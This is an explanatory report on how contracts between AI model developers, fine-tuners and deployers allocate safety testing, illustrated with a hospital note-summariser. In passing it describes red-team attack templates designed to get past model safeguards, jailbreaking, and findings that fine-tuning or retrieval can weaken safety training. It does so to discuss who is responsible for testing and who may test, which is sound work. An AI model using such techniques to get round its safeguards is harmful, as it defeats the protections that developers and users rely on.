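# How contracts between AI model developers, fine-tuners and deployers allocate safety testing

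## The companies in the chain, the kinds of testing and the clauses that matter

Most AI products reach their users through several companies. One company trains a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and sells access to it. Another adapts the model to a particular job, and a third provides the result to customers, patients or staff. The contracts between these companies include terms of service, software licences and purchase agreements. They influence who tests the product for harm, who has permission to test it, and who pays for any harm if nobody tested it.

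AI supply chains can be long and complicated. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used them to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application builders and investors. Many organisations hold several roles at once. The researchers warn that responsibility fragments when so many organisations produce a system jointly. They also acknowledge that public documents omit private deals. This gap matters here because negotiated agreements about testing are usually private.

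### A tool that summarises doctors' notes

Suppose a software company wants to sell hospitals a tool that summarises a patient's past notes in one paragraph for the doctor to read before an appointment. The company pays a *model developer*, which trains a general-purpose model and offers it through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The software company becomes a *fine-tuner* when it trains that model further on several thousand notes paired with good summaries. A hospital that buys the tool for its doctors is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI product into use, though European law uses that word more narrowly. The patient has signed no contract with the software company or the model developer.

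Suppose the notes record a penicillin allergy, the summary leaves it out, and the doctor prescribes penicillin. Who could have foreseen this?

The model developer knows its training data, the weaknesses it has found so far and its own test results, but not what this hospital's notes look like or that a hurried doctor will read the summary instead of the notes. The fine-tuner knows the data, instructions and output filters it added, but about the original training it knows only what the developer chooses to document. The hospital has the notes and the doctors, and over time it sees the incidents. It cannot inspect the model and may employ nobody who would know how, and the patient sees only the prescription.

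How much a developer controls and knows about the model's use depends partly on how the fine-tuner obtains it. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that a developer offering only an API keeps a good deal of control. It can restrict and even monitor what customers do, and nobody else can correct the underlying model. A developer that hands over the model for the buyer to retrain knows less about the resulting model.

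Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of the system. They give three explanations for risks that go unseen further down the chain: companies keep what they know confidential, a company does not realise it has created a risk, or the risk arises from how several companies' parts work together and appears only in use. Any of these could explain the missing allergy.

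### Testing the model and testing the product

*Model-level testing* means testing the general model by itself, before anyone knows what product it will be used in. The developer might measure how often the model states falsehoods, whether it gives dangerous instructions, or how much worse it performs in Welsh than in English. *Application-level testing* means testing the finished product with its own instructions, data, filters and users. For the hospital tool, that would include running it on real notes and counting the allergies it leaves out.

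*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known proposal for dividing this work, and its researchers all work at Google DeepMind, a model developer. They separate three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation examines what the system produces and its technical parts. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, and systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions, the economy and society. They give AI developers primary responsibility for capability evaluation. They think application builders are best placed to evaluate human interaction, and should also test any technical part they alter, for instance by fine-tuning. They think governments and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic impact.

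Under that scheme, the model developer would measure how often the model loses facts when it summarises. The fine-tuner would watch doctors use the tool and check whether they still open the full notes. A health authority might find out, over some years, whether hospitals with such tools record more medication errors. The scheme sensibly assigns each test to whoever is best placed to run it, but a company is not obliged or paid to test just because it is well placed to do so. The scheme also has no separate role for a hospital that buys the product ready-made.

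The developer's tests are not enough, partly because the product may behave differently from the model inside it. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's government technology agency, cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. In other experiments, a model became less safe when it was given a retrieval system, which fetches documents and adds them to the user's question, or after small changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives its model. So the fine-tuner in the example could train on harmless medical notes and end up with a less safe model than the one the developer tested.

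Goh and colleagues propose a way to test the finished application. An organisation lists the harms that matter for its product and writes prompts meant to provoke them. It sends these to the application through a single connection and treats everything behind it as a black box. A classifier, a keyword search or another language model judges each answer, and the safety score is the share of prompts that get a safe answer. The team piloted the method on two public-facing chatbots, using 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 made by wrapping the basic ones in known attack templates. The chatbots' responses differed notably, which the team attributes to their configuration and context. The tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to address them before release.

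What counts as a failure depends on the product too. Goh and colleagues would not put a biology-teaching chatbot through their tests for medical advice, because it is supposed to discuss medicine. A note summariser that refused medical content would be useless. Their score covers only responses to attacks, and they say that usefulness needs a separate evaluation. The hospital's tool could score 100% and still leave the allergy out of a summary, so somebody has to compare its summaries with the notes. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a similar real case. Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports, and its testing with the consultancy SoftServe covered the accuracy of the summaries and their fit with clinical guidelines.

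Application tests cannot replace the developer's tests either. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot search the training data, and a flaw in the general model may appear in every product that uses it, so each customer would have to discover it separately. Goh and colleagues worry that their own framework may shift the burden away from model developers, and they insist that it complements developers' tests rather than replacing them. Good results before launch are not conclusive. The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, found in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* that controlled testing alone does not adequately reproduce how AI medical devices perform in the real world, and it wants companies to plan their monitoring from the outset.

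### Clauses that affect testing

Seven kinds of clause recur in these contracts. The specimens below are inventions for the hospital example, simpler than anything a lawyer would sign.

| Clause | What it does | Invented specimen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty disclaimer | The seller declines to promise that the product is accurate, safe or fit for a purpose. | "We supply the model as it is and do not promise that its output is correct." |
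| Usage policy | The model developer sets rules on what customers may build or do, and the contract makes them binding. | "A clinician must read every summary before anyone acts on it." |
| Indemnity | One party promises to cover the other's losses from specified claims. | "Supplier will pay any damages that Hospital owes because a summary was wrong." |
| Liability cap | The parties limit what one can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. | "Neither party owes the other more than the last twelve months' fees." |
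| Flow-down clause | A supplier must put the same obligations into its own suppliers' contracts. | "Supplier will obtain from its model developer every promise it makes here." |
| Right to test or audit | The buyer may examine the product or the seller's records, or send someone independent to do it. | "Hospital may test the tool at any time and may publish the results." |
| Notice of model changes | The seller must warn the buyer before it alters or replaces the model. | "Supplier will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model." |

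A right to test affects testing directly. Disclaimers, indemnities and liability caps can affect it without mentioning it, because they change who pays for losses and therefore which company has a reason to test. Usage policies can require checks or restrict them. A rule that a clinician must read every summary makes the hospital responsible for checking, while a rule against provoking the model into harmful output could, on a strict reading, forbid the prompts used in an application test. A flow-down clause works only if the supplier has enough bargaining power to get its own supplier to agree. If the fine-tuner signs one and the model developer then refuses the terms, the fine-tuner is in breach and the hospital doesn't get the promise it wanted.

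### Four questions and three gaps

Four questions bring out what any such contract does about testing:

- Who must test?
- Who may test?
- Who has the access and information to test?
- Who bears the cost of an untested harm?

A contract can settle one of these and leave the rest open. Suppose the hospital promises the fine-tuner that it will "validate the tool on its own patients' notes before clinical use". The hospital must then test, but it is less clear whether it may test thoroughly if the fine-tuner has passed on the developer's rule against trying to provoke bad output from the model. The promise does not oblige the fine-tuner to disclose that its training notes came only from adult wards, so the hospital may not think to test carefully on notes from its children's ward. If the contract has no term about losses, the hospital also does not know what it could recover. A generous indemnity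 settles who pays for losses but does not require any company in the chain to test.

A *testing gap* is a foreseeable harm that nobody has tested for in the product as deployed. It comes about in three ways.

In the simplest case, no contract gave anyone the duty to check the summaries for omissions. The developer tested the general model, the fine-tuner checked that the summaries read well, and the hospital assumed that someone had looked for omissions.

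Testing can also go undone because the party responsible for it did not or could not do it. The hospital promised in its contract to do the validation, but it had no staff for the work, or it had staff who could not see what the fine-tuner had changed. This may be worse than a contract that assigns the testing to no one, because the other companies can point to the clause and stop worrying.

Someone may also have tested the product, but in an earlier version. The hospital ran its checks in March. In June the model developer replaced the model behind the API, so the March results describe a version that patients will not use. A clause requiring 30 days' notice helps only if someone retests before the change takes effect, and that takes money and staff as well as time.

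### People outside the contract

In general a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The hospital and the fine-tuner can agree on how to share a loss, but their agreement does not by itself remove the patient's claim. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the patient £500,000, and the hospital's contract with the fine-tuner caps recovery at one year's fees, which are £40,000. The hospital then bears at least £460,000 of the loss. With an uncapped indemnity, the fine-tuner would owe the hospital the whole sum, but the hospital would recover only what the fine-tuner could pay.

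American law has a precedent on this point in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which Brown retells. New York's highest court held that a car maker could not put a car on the market without subjecting its component parts to "ordinary and simple tests". MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, which had bought the defective wheel from another manufacturer. Neither MacPherson nor the dealer could see much of how Buick made its cars.

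The patient also seems to have a claim under English law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that victims already have remedies in contract, negligence and product liability, among other areas. The statement covers unintended harm and, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, is not legally binding. It also holds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). So the patient may have a good claim, but only against the hospital or the fine-tuner. This also gives developers a reason not to test, because a developer that has tested its model for omissions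 in medical text would struggle to call them unforeseeable, although a court might also ask what a developer that never tested ought to have known.

### Research on accountability in supply chains

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, introduced the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a chain beyond which a company cannot see, often only a step or two away. Assessing a risk requires knowing how a system came about and how people use it, and they argue that in many cases no company knows enough about both. They therefore doubt that risk assessment is the right tool for governing such systems at all. That goes further than necessary, because companies can share test results. Brown suggests doing this through contracts, which can assign responsibility for assessing particular risks and require companies to pass documentation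 down the chain and fault reports back up. Brown adds that small buyers may lack the power to negotiate any of these terms.

Interviews with engineers suggest that habit is also part of the difficulty. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. One researcher working far from any end use compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had gone on to make gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components said the client who deploys the service was ultimately responsible. Closer to the users, the technical lead of a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients was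 glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers. A student building cancer-detection software said he did not know what the X-ray machine looked like.

The sample is small, Widder and Nafus recruited part of it through their own contacts, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. The interviews record what engineers believed about their responsibilities, but not how often a test went undone as a result. They do make the first kind of gap, where no one had the duty, plausible, because few of these engineers would have taken on a job that no contract assigned.

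Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers of AI services use standard agreements to keep control, reserving the right to change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming accountability for what happens when customers use it. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, finds their case persuasive on the whole but replies that critics of standard contracts may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate a separate agreement for every link in a chain that keeps changing. Both points seem right. A developer with many customers will not bargain with each of them over who tests what, so a small fine-tuner's contract is, in practice, the developer's published terms.

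## The standard terms of model providers

A fine-tuner that buys access to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google accepts a business agreement, a usage policy and often further terms for particular products. It may not have to sign. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, using the service is enough to accept the terms.

The companies revise these documents often. The OpenAI agreement in the table below is the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, dates a later revision to December 2025. The passages on damages and termination that ConductAtlas quotes from that revision match the May wording, and its machine-written summary gives the same liability cap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) date from 13 November 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect a week later. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* carry no version date, but Anthropic's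 *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) date from 23 March 2026 and supplement its general API terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Agreement: May 2025. Usage policies: 20 November 2026 | Commercial terms: undated. Usage policy: 12 November 2026 | Additional terms: 23 March 2026 |
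| Evaluating outputs | The customer alone is responsible for evaluating accuracy and suitability | The customer is responsible for evaluating suitability before using or sharing outputs | The customer is responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and factuality tools |
| Warranties | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | Anthropic has authority to make the contract; otherwise "as is" | No promise of accuracy; an explicit disclaimer for robotics models |
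| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | None in the additional terms |
| High-risk uses | No automated high-stakes actions without human review | A qualified person reviews recommendations, and the people affected learn that AI was involved | No use in clinical practice or to give medical advice |
| Notice of model changes | Only when an update materially reduces functionality | No promise | No promise in the additional terms |

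### A duty to evaluate, but no defined test

None of the three companies requires customers to run a defined safety test. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for its use. The equivalent clause in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) mentioned human review, but OpenAI had dropped that by May 2025. Anthropic asks slightly more of its customers, who must consider where human review is appropriate and must warn their own users to check factual statements independently. Google lets the customer choose safety settings, though it may review applications that use less restrictive ones. None of the three specifies how many outputs to check, what error rate is too high or what records to keep.

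The company that makes the hospital's note summariser could read fifty summaries, find them convincing and start selling, or it could have clinicians compare five thousand summaries with the original notes. Either way, it could say that it had evaluated the outputs, and the developer would struggle to show that the quicker check broke the contract.

Suppose the contract required the fine-tuner to have clinicians compare 500 summaries with the patients' notes and count the missing allergies. A fine-tuner that skipped this test would be in breach at once, even if no patient came to harm, and both the developer and the hospital could ask for the results. If the fine-tuner is instead responsible only for the outcome, the contract may have no practical effect until somebody is hurt and makes a claim. A small company that could never pay a large award then has less reason to test than its legal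 responsibility suggests.

One reason to let customers choose their own tests is that a developer does not know whether they will summarise medical notes or write advertisements, and a single test for both would be nearly useless. Another is that a company might pass a prescribed test and then stop looking for other faults. Making the customer pay for mistakes gives it a reason to choose tests that would catch them. But this works only if the customer can afford the losses and knows enough to choose good tests, and many small fine-tuners meet neither condition. Standard contracts can include testing duties, as Microsoft's does by making testing a condition of its copyright indemnity.

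### Rules for high-risk uses

Anthropic comes closest to prescribing a check. In eleven areas, including medicine, credit and employment, it requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation before someone relies or acts on it, and that person must have the authority to change it. An earlier update limited Anthropic's high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, but the November 2026 policy covers anyone who uses its products to make such recommendations.

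A company that drops the required human reviewer to save money takes a considerable financial risk. If a customer breaks the usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic as a result, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment, and the liability cap does not apply.

Reviewing individual outputs does not replace testing the product. A doctor reading one summary cannot tell that the tool leaves out an allergy in one case in fifty, and she will not notice a missing allergy unless she opens the full notes. The rule may not cover the summariser anyway, because Anthropic exempts internal summarisation that is not itself the final recommendation. In the penicillin example, the doctor made the decision without a recommendation from the tool.

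OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited the automation of high-stakes decisions without human review. The 2026 version widens the rule to high-stakes "actions", which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. OpenAI also reworded its rule on advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, to address anyone who builds or offers a tool that gives such advice without a professional's involvement. The new wording covers fine-tuners more clearly. In its service terms, OpenAI adds that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users of its healthcare product should always verify the information it gives.

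Google prohibits clinical use of the Gemini API and any use that requires approval from a medical device regulator. The builder of the hospital's summariser would have to find another model or negotiate different terms. The prohibition gives Google less reason to test for clinical harms, and a strong defence if a customer ignores it. If a company used the API clinically without reading the terms, its patients would be relying on a model whose developer had no reason to expect that use.

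Google is unusually frank that its testing is incomplete, requiring customers who use its robotics models to acknowledge that it has not tested them with every make and model of robot. Customers operate the hardware at their own risk and may not use the models for safety-critical work. Robot makers can infer from the warning that they need to test, but the terms do not list the hardware that Google did test.

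### Who pays

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are uneven. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's application, even if the customer has broken no rule. OpenAI's indemnity to the customer covers intellectual property claims but not injuries.

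Suppose the summariser's maker paid OpenAI £30,000 last year, and a patient wins £500,000 from the maker. Unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, the maker can recover at most £30,000 from it, and only by showing that OpenAI broke the contract. If the patient instead sues OpenAI and wins £500,000, the maker owes OpenAI that amount plus reasonable legal fees. OpenAI must cover whatever the maker cannot pay, so it has some reason to care whether small customers test their products, but it does not require them to.

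Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to data the customer supplies or to uses that break its usage policy or certain other rules. A careful fine-tuner would therefore have to indemnify Anthropic less often, though a claim over a bad summary might still count as related to the patient's notes, which the customer supplied.

The hospital is not a party to these agreements. OpenAI states that its agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the hospital can enforce only what its own supplier has promised. The supplier may well want to promise no more than it was promised.

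### What customers learn about the model

OpenAI's agreement gives customers much better evidence about security than about model behaviour. An independent auditor has examined OpenAI's security controls, and a customer can request the latest report once a year. If OpenAI materially weakens its security, the customer may end the contract. If OpenAI fails to meet its security commitments, it can also be liable for indirect losses, up to the liability cap. The agreement gives customers no comparable right to safety test results, a list of known failures or a description of the training data.

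Even the security reports may not reach the hospital. OpenAI treats them as confidential, and a customer may pass them only to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need them. A hospital that buys the customer's product does not clearly belong to any of those groups.

All three companies also prohibit reverse engineering, but a fine-tuner can still test a lot. It can count missing allergies without seeing inside the model, as long as it has the notes, the summaries and a clinician. It is much harder to find out why the model drops allergies, or whether the developer ever tested it on children's records.

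A fine-tuner may not learn that the model has changed, either. OpenAI promises notice only when an update materially reduces the functionality of its services. A new model that writes better summaries on average but omits allergies more often probably would not trigger notice. A customer who does receive notice has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is very little time to retest a medical product, and must then give thirty days' notice.

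OpenAI promises at least thirty days' notice of most contract changes that materially affect customers, and Anthropic promises thirty days' notice of most changes to its terms. Neither makes the same promise about changes to the model. Updates to OpenAI's agreement and policies generally do not apply to order forms that both sides have already signed, so a large customer with a signed form could keep last year's usage policy while OpenAI replaces the model behind the customer's product.

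When a customer fine-tunes a model through Google's API, Google may keep the training data so that the model can be retuned when the supported models change. The retuned model would have the same training examples but a different base model, so earlier test results might no longer apply. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, which makes retesting easier, but none of these terms guarantees for how long.

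### Surveys of AI contracts

The most direct comparison of developers' terms is *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute read the public terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023 to test an argument then current in the debate over Europe's AI Act. The argument was that lawmakers could limit regulation to the companies at the end of the supply chain, because those companies would demand safety information and guarantees from their suppliers.

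The Future of Life Institute found no such guarantees. All five developers offered their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. According to the text, all five also capped their liability at $200 or the price paid, but the accompanying table marks only four as doing so.

The review is useful as history, but its sample is small and it comes from a group that wanted model developers to be regulated. Meta's and Inflection's documents governed chatbots for the public, so they provide little information about sales to businesses. The institute also called the burden that checking places on small companies "insurmountable" without presenting evidence from any of them. Some of the terms have since become more favorable to customers. In 2023 Anthropic asked business customers to indemnify it against essentially any claim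 related to their access, well beyond what it asks now.

A second set of figures comes from TermScout, a company that certifies the fairness of technology contracts. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Olga Mack, an affiliate of Stanford's legal technology centre, CodeX, compares TermScout's data on AI vendors with its data on ordinary online software.

| Term in the vendor's contract | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
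| --- | --- | --- |
| Warrants compliance with documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

The first row matters most for testing. If a vendor's documentation states that a summariser preserves allergies and the contract warrants compliance with the documentation, the vendor has a reason to check that it does. Without the warranty, the buyer has to check this itself or accept the risk. OpenAI gives such a warranty and Anthropic does not. But the warranty covers only what the documentation states, so it would not help the hospital if the documentation never mentioned allergies.

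Mack does not report how many AI contracts were in the sample or how TermScout chose them. The AI percentages in the article could all come from as few as 24 contracts, in which case the 17% would be four contracts, though the sample may have been much larger. "AI vendors" could include companies that sell finished applications as well as those that train models, and vendors whose contracts reach a certification platform may not be typical. The figures suggest that AI vendors promise less about performance than other software companies do, but they are too poorly documented to show how much less.

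Neither survey shows what large customers negotiate privately. A bank might have secured advance notice of every model change, or the right to see a developer's test results, and outsiders would probably never know. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, forbids either party from making public statements about it without written permission.

Some public-sector contract documents are available. The contract between California State University and OpenAI (2026), published by the news outlet CalMatters, uses OpenAI's own enterprise form from November 2024. Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, has versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms in its contract files, and these still make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs. Individual agencies may have negotiated better terms in their own orders, but their starting point is the same as a small company's.

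### Limits on testing by customers and outsiders

Companies that make customers responsible for evaluation also restrict how customers may test. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in a list that also includes terrorism and weapons development. The ban on unsolicited testing was in place by October 2025. OpenAI's policy does not define "unsolicited safety testing", and elsewhere it allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" subject to its other rules.

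A company that checks its own summaries for missing allergies is surely doing what OpenAI asks. It is less clear whether OpenAI permits tests like those of Goh and colleagues, because their attack templates are designed to get around safeguards. A cautious lawyer would want OpenAI's written permission before anyone used such templates, even on the company's own product.

Anthropic more explicitly prohibits jailbreaking (instructing a model in ways that get past its restrictions) without its prior authorisation. Its rules on attacking computer networks make an exception for security research on systems that the researcher owns or operates, but its jailbreaking rule does not. A fine-tuner also owns only its application, not the model inside it. Google also forbids attempts to bypass its protective measures. It may grant exceptions for scientific or educational purposes, according to a machine-written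 summary by ConductAtlas.

OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks these rules, and a customer that bypasses safety measures loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. If the summariser's maker ran unapproved attack tests through its live account, a suspension could cut off the hospital's doctors in the middle of a clinic. The developers have a reason for such rules: a malicious user and a conscientious tester may send the same prompts, so an exception for anyone who claimed to be testing would be easy to abuse.

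Independent researchers are in a weaker position than customers because they have no product of their own to evaluate. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that developers' terms and account suspensions discourage good-faith safety research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They proposed a legal safe harbour, a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. Some developers already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute, partly because the developer chooses who takes part.

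Their follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It recommends standard reports, disclosure programmes for a wide range of flaws, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. The shared system would matter a good deal in a supply chain. If a researcher discovers that a model tends to leave allergies out of medical text, the companies that fine-tune or deploy the model need to know, as well as its developer.

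A safe harbour would settle who may test, but it would not require anyone to test or pay for the work. It also would not give researchers access to the hospital's notes or to a tool behind the hospital's login, so it would help model-level testing more than application-level testing.

The developers' policies still rely on selective permission. In November 2026 OpenAI kept its ban on unsolicited testing but allowed itself to make exceptions for particular partners. Anthropic can authorise jailbreaking in advance, and has programmes through which some cyber security and life sciences users can apply for adjusted safeguards. In October 2026 it also gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access inside the company, and it has no veto over what they publish. This makes METR's work more independent, since a developer with a veto could suppress an embarrassing result. But the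 arrangement covers only one organisation, which Anthropic chose, and gives fine-tuners and hospitals no new right to test.

### The developers' case, and a reply

Model developers have a good argument for leaving much of the testing to customers. They cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model or test an application, such as a hospital tool, that they have never seen. They do test their models and publish many of the results in documents often called system cards. OpenAI points out that it publishes what its systems can and cannot do and gives moderation tools to developers who build on them. A fine-tuner can use the published information to choose a model and decide what to examine more closely.

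A published test result is not usually a contractual promise. Suppose the summariser's maker chooses an Anthropic model because its system card shows few errors on medical text, and the model then does badly on real notes. Anthropic disclaims any warranty of accuracy and states that its terms, with the documents they incorporate, are the entire understanding between the parties. It does not name system cards among those documents. Anthropic could face other legal trouble if it deliberately published a false figure, but probably not if an honest result failed to carry over to this hospital.

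OpenAI's customers have a slightly stronger basis for a claim. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, which it defines to include documentation it publishes. A customer could argue that this covers a system card. OpenAI could reply that a system card reports a model's results on certain tests and does not describe how the service will perform for everyone. It could add that it expressly declines to promise accurate outputs. Even if the customer won, the liability cap would normally limit damages to a year's fees.

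The developers' argument justifies leaving application-level tests to customers, but it does not explain why developers promise so little about their own tests. Even without knowing how customers will use a model, a developer could warrant that it ran the tests it reports and that the results apply to the version on sale. It could also agree to warn customers before replacing that version.

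## Microsoft's copyright indemnity, which requires the customer to test

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform, and promises to defend customers against copyright infringement suits over what the models produce. A company that builds its own product on these models gets that protection only if it has tested the product for copied material and can show Microsoft a report.

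Microsoft first made the promise in September 2023, for its own Copilot assistants. Microsoft (2023) then extended it to the Azure OpenAI Service, which companies use to build their own applications, and agreed to defend the case and pay any judgment against a customer. It now calls the promise the Customer Copyright Commitment.

### The conditions

Under Microsoft's current product terms, the commitment covers intellectual property claims about a product's output if the customer meets five conditions:

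1. The customer did not disable or evade the product's content filters or other safety systems while producing the disputed output.
2. It did not modify, use or distribute the output in a way that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe someone's rights.
3. It had sufficient rights to the material it put in, including any data it used to customise the model.
4. The claim is not about a trademark.
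5. If the product has configurable instructions or safety systems, the customer adopted every safeguard on a separate list.

The third condition implies that a fine-tuner can keep the indemnity, provided it had the right to use its training data. The fifth requires the customer to test. SAMexpert, a consultancy that advises on Microsoft licences, says this duty applies even to customers who keep the default settings.

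Microsoft's separate list, the *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, has required two safeguards for every product built on Azure OpenAI since December 2023. The system prompt must tell the model not to infringe copyright, and Microsoft offers sample wording. The customer must also evaluate its product with tests designed to detect other people's content in the output, using red teaming, systematic measurement or an equivalent method. If the tests find significant and continuing copying, the customer must address it. The customer must keep a report of the results and fixes, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

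Some products need filters too. A writing assistant must block text that matches protected material and must block attempts to jailbreak the model. A coding tool may flag protected code instead of blocking it, but then the customer must comply with any licence the tool cites. Some customers run the filters asynchronously, so users may see text before the check is complete. The commitment does not cover text that the filter later flags as protected.

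This is application-level testing, and Microsoft states that customers need not test its own services directly. The list does not oblige Microsoft or OpenAI to test the underlying model either. Because Microsoft asks customers to red-team their own products for copied text, the list largely settles whether they may do so, which OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" leaves in doubt. Microsoft's acceptable use policy still forbids evading a system prompt's restrictions to gain unauthorised access or disrupt a service.

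Microsoft also offers a tool that makes some testing cheaper. Its *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes how one language model attacks the customer's application and another labels the application's answers for content risks. A small company without a red team could use the tool, but it would rely on a Microsoft-hosted model to judge the results.

### A claim with and without the report

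Suppose the company that makes the hospital's note summariser builds on Azure OpenAI and adds a feature that writes leaflets for patients about their conditions. Before launch, it generates 2,000 leaflets and compares them with published ones. Thirty contain several sentences from one publisher's guide. The company changes its system prompt, turns on the filter for protected text, repeats the test, finds no copying and saves the results.

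Eighteen months later the publisher sues over a leaflet that slipped through. It wins £300,000, and the defence costs another £150,000. If the company has its report and can show that it met the other conditions, Microsoft pays the whole £450,000. If the company never ran the test, Microsoft can refuse to pay, even if the test would have found nothing, because the company has to prove that it complied with each requirement.

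The company needs evidence of testing to get the cover it wants, so it has a reason to pay for the test before anyone complains, without a regulator having to inspect anything. The cover alone justifies a £5,000 test if the chance of such a claim is above about 1.1% (£5,000 divided by £450,000). The company also benefits from finding and removing copied text.

A company with few assets has less incentive to test. If this one had only £50,000, it could lose no more than that, so the test would pay for itself only if the chance of a claim were above 10%. A hospital could restore the incentive by refusing to buy from a supplier that had let its cover lapse.

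### How much testing the condition secures

As under the other developers' terms, the customer decides how many outputs to check. Microsoft does not define "significant" copying either, and it need not review the report until there is a claim. The customer can run the test itself. A customer that does the minimum takes a risk, because Microsoft might reject its report when the customer most needs the money.

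The list also does not specify when the customer should repeat the test. A report could go out of date when the model changes, as the hospital's March checks did. A sensible customer would retest anyway, because Microsoft could argue that the old report describes a different product.

The incentive also depends on customers knowing about the condition. When the indemnity launched, an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that studies the company's products and licences, warned that customers might assume they were covered. In *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services* (2025), the firm's David Berry judged that few customers would meet the conditions. If he is right, many companies have not done the required tests and are not covered.

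Keeping up with the conditions takes some work. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that in June Microsoft removed a sentence naming Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, as a covered product, without announcing the change. Copilot Studio remained covered because the separate list of covered products still named it. But a customer that connects an outside model to Copilot Studio loses cover for that model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

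In August Microsoft reworded the fifth condition so that it applies to every configurable product. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes that month's edit to the relevant terms only as a minor clarification about responsible use. Customers usually get six months to adopt a new safeguard on an existing service, but they can do so only if they notice it.

### Other developers' copyright indemnities

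Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced copyright indemnities for business customers in the last three months of 2023. Google's covered claims over its training data and the output of certain cloud products, but not output that a customer had intentionally created or used to infringe. Anthropic's covered claims over its services and their outputs, except those arising from the customer's modifications to either. On its face, that exclusion could apply to an edited output as well as an altered model.

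OpenAI's version was called Copyright Shield. Redress Compliance's *The IP Risk That Enterprise Buyers Are Not Accounting For* warns that a company that customises an OpenAI model with its own training data may lose cover for the model's output. The consultancy also says the cover excludes customers who knew of a possible infringement and went ahead. It rates Microsoft's commitment as the broadest on the market.

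Under Microsoft's conditions, a fine-tuner can keep its protection by using data it has rights to and testing the result. An exclusion for fine-tuned models removes the protection however carefully the company tests, so the company's only added incentive to test is that it now bears the loss itself.

### No equivalent for injuries

All four indemnities concern intellectual property. None covers claims that a product injured someone, discriminated against a job applicant or gave dangerous advice. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment* (2023) noted that Microsoft's indemnity did not cover defamation either.

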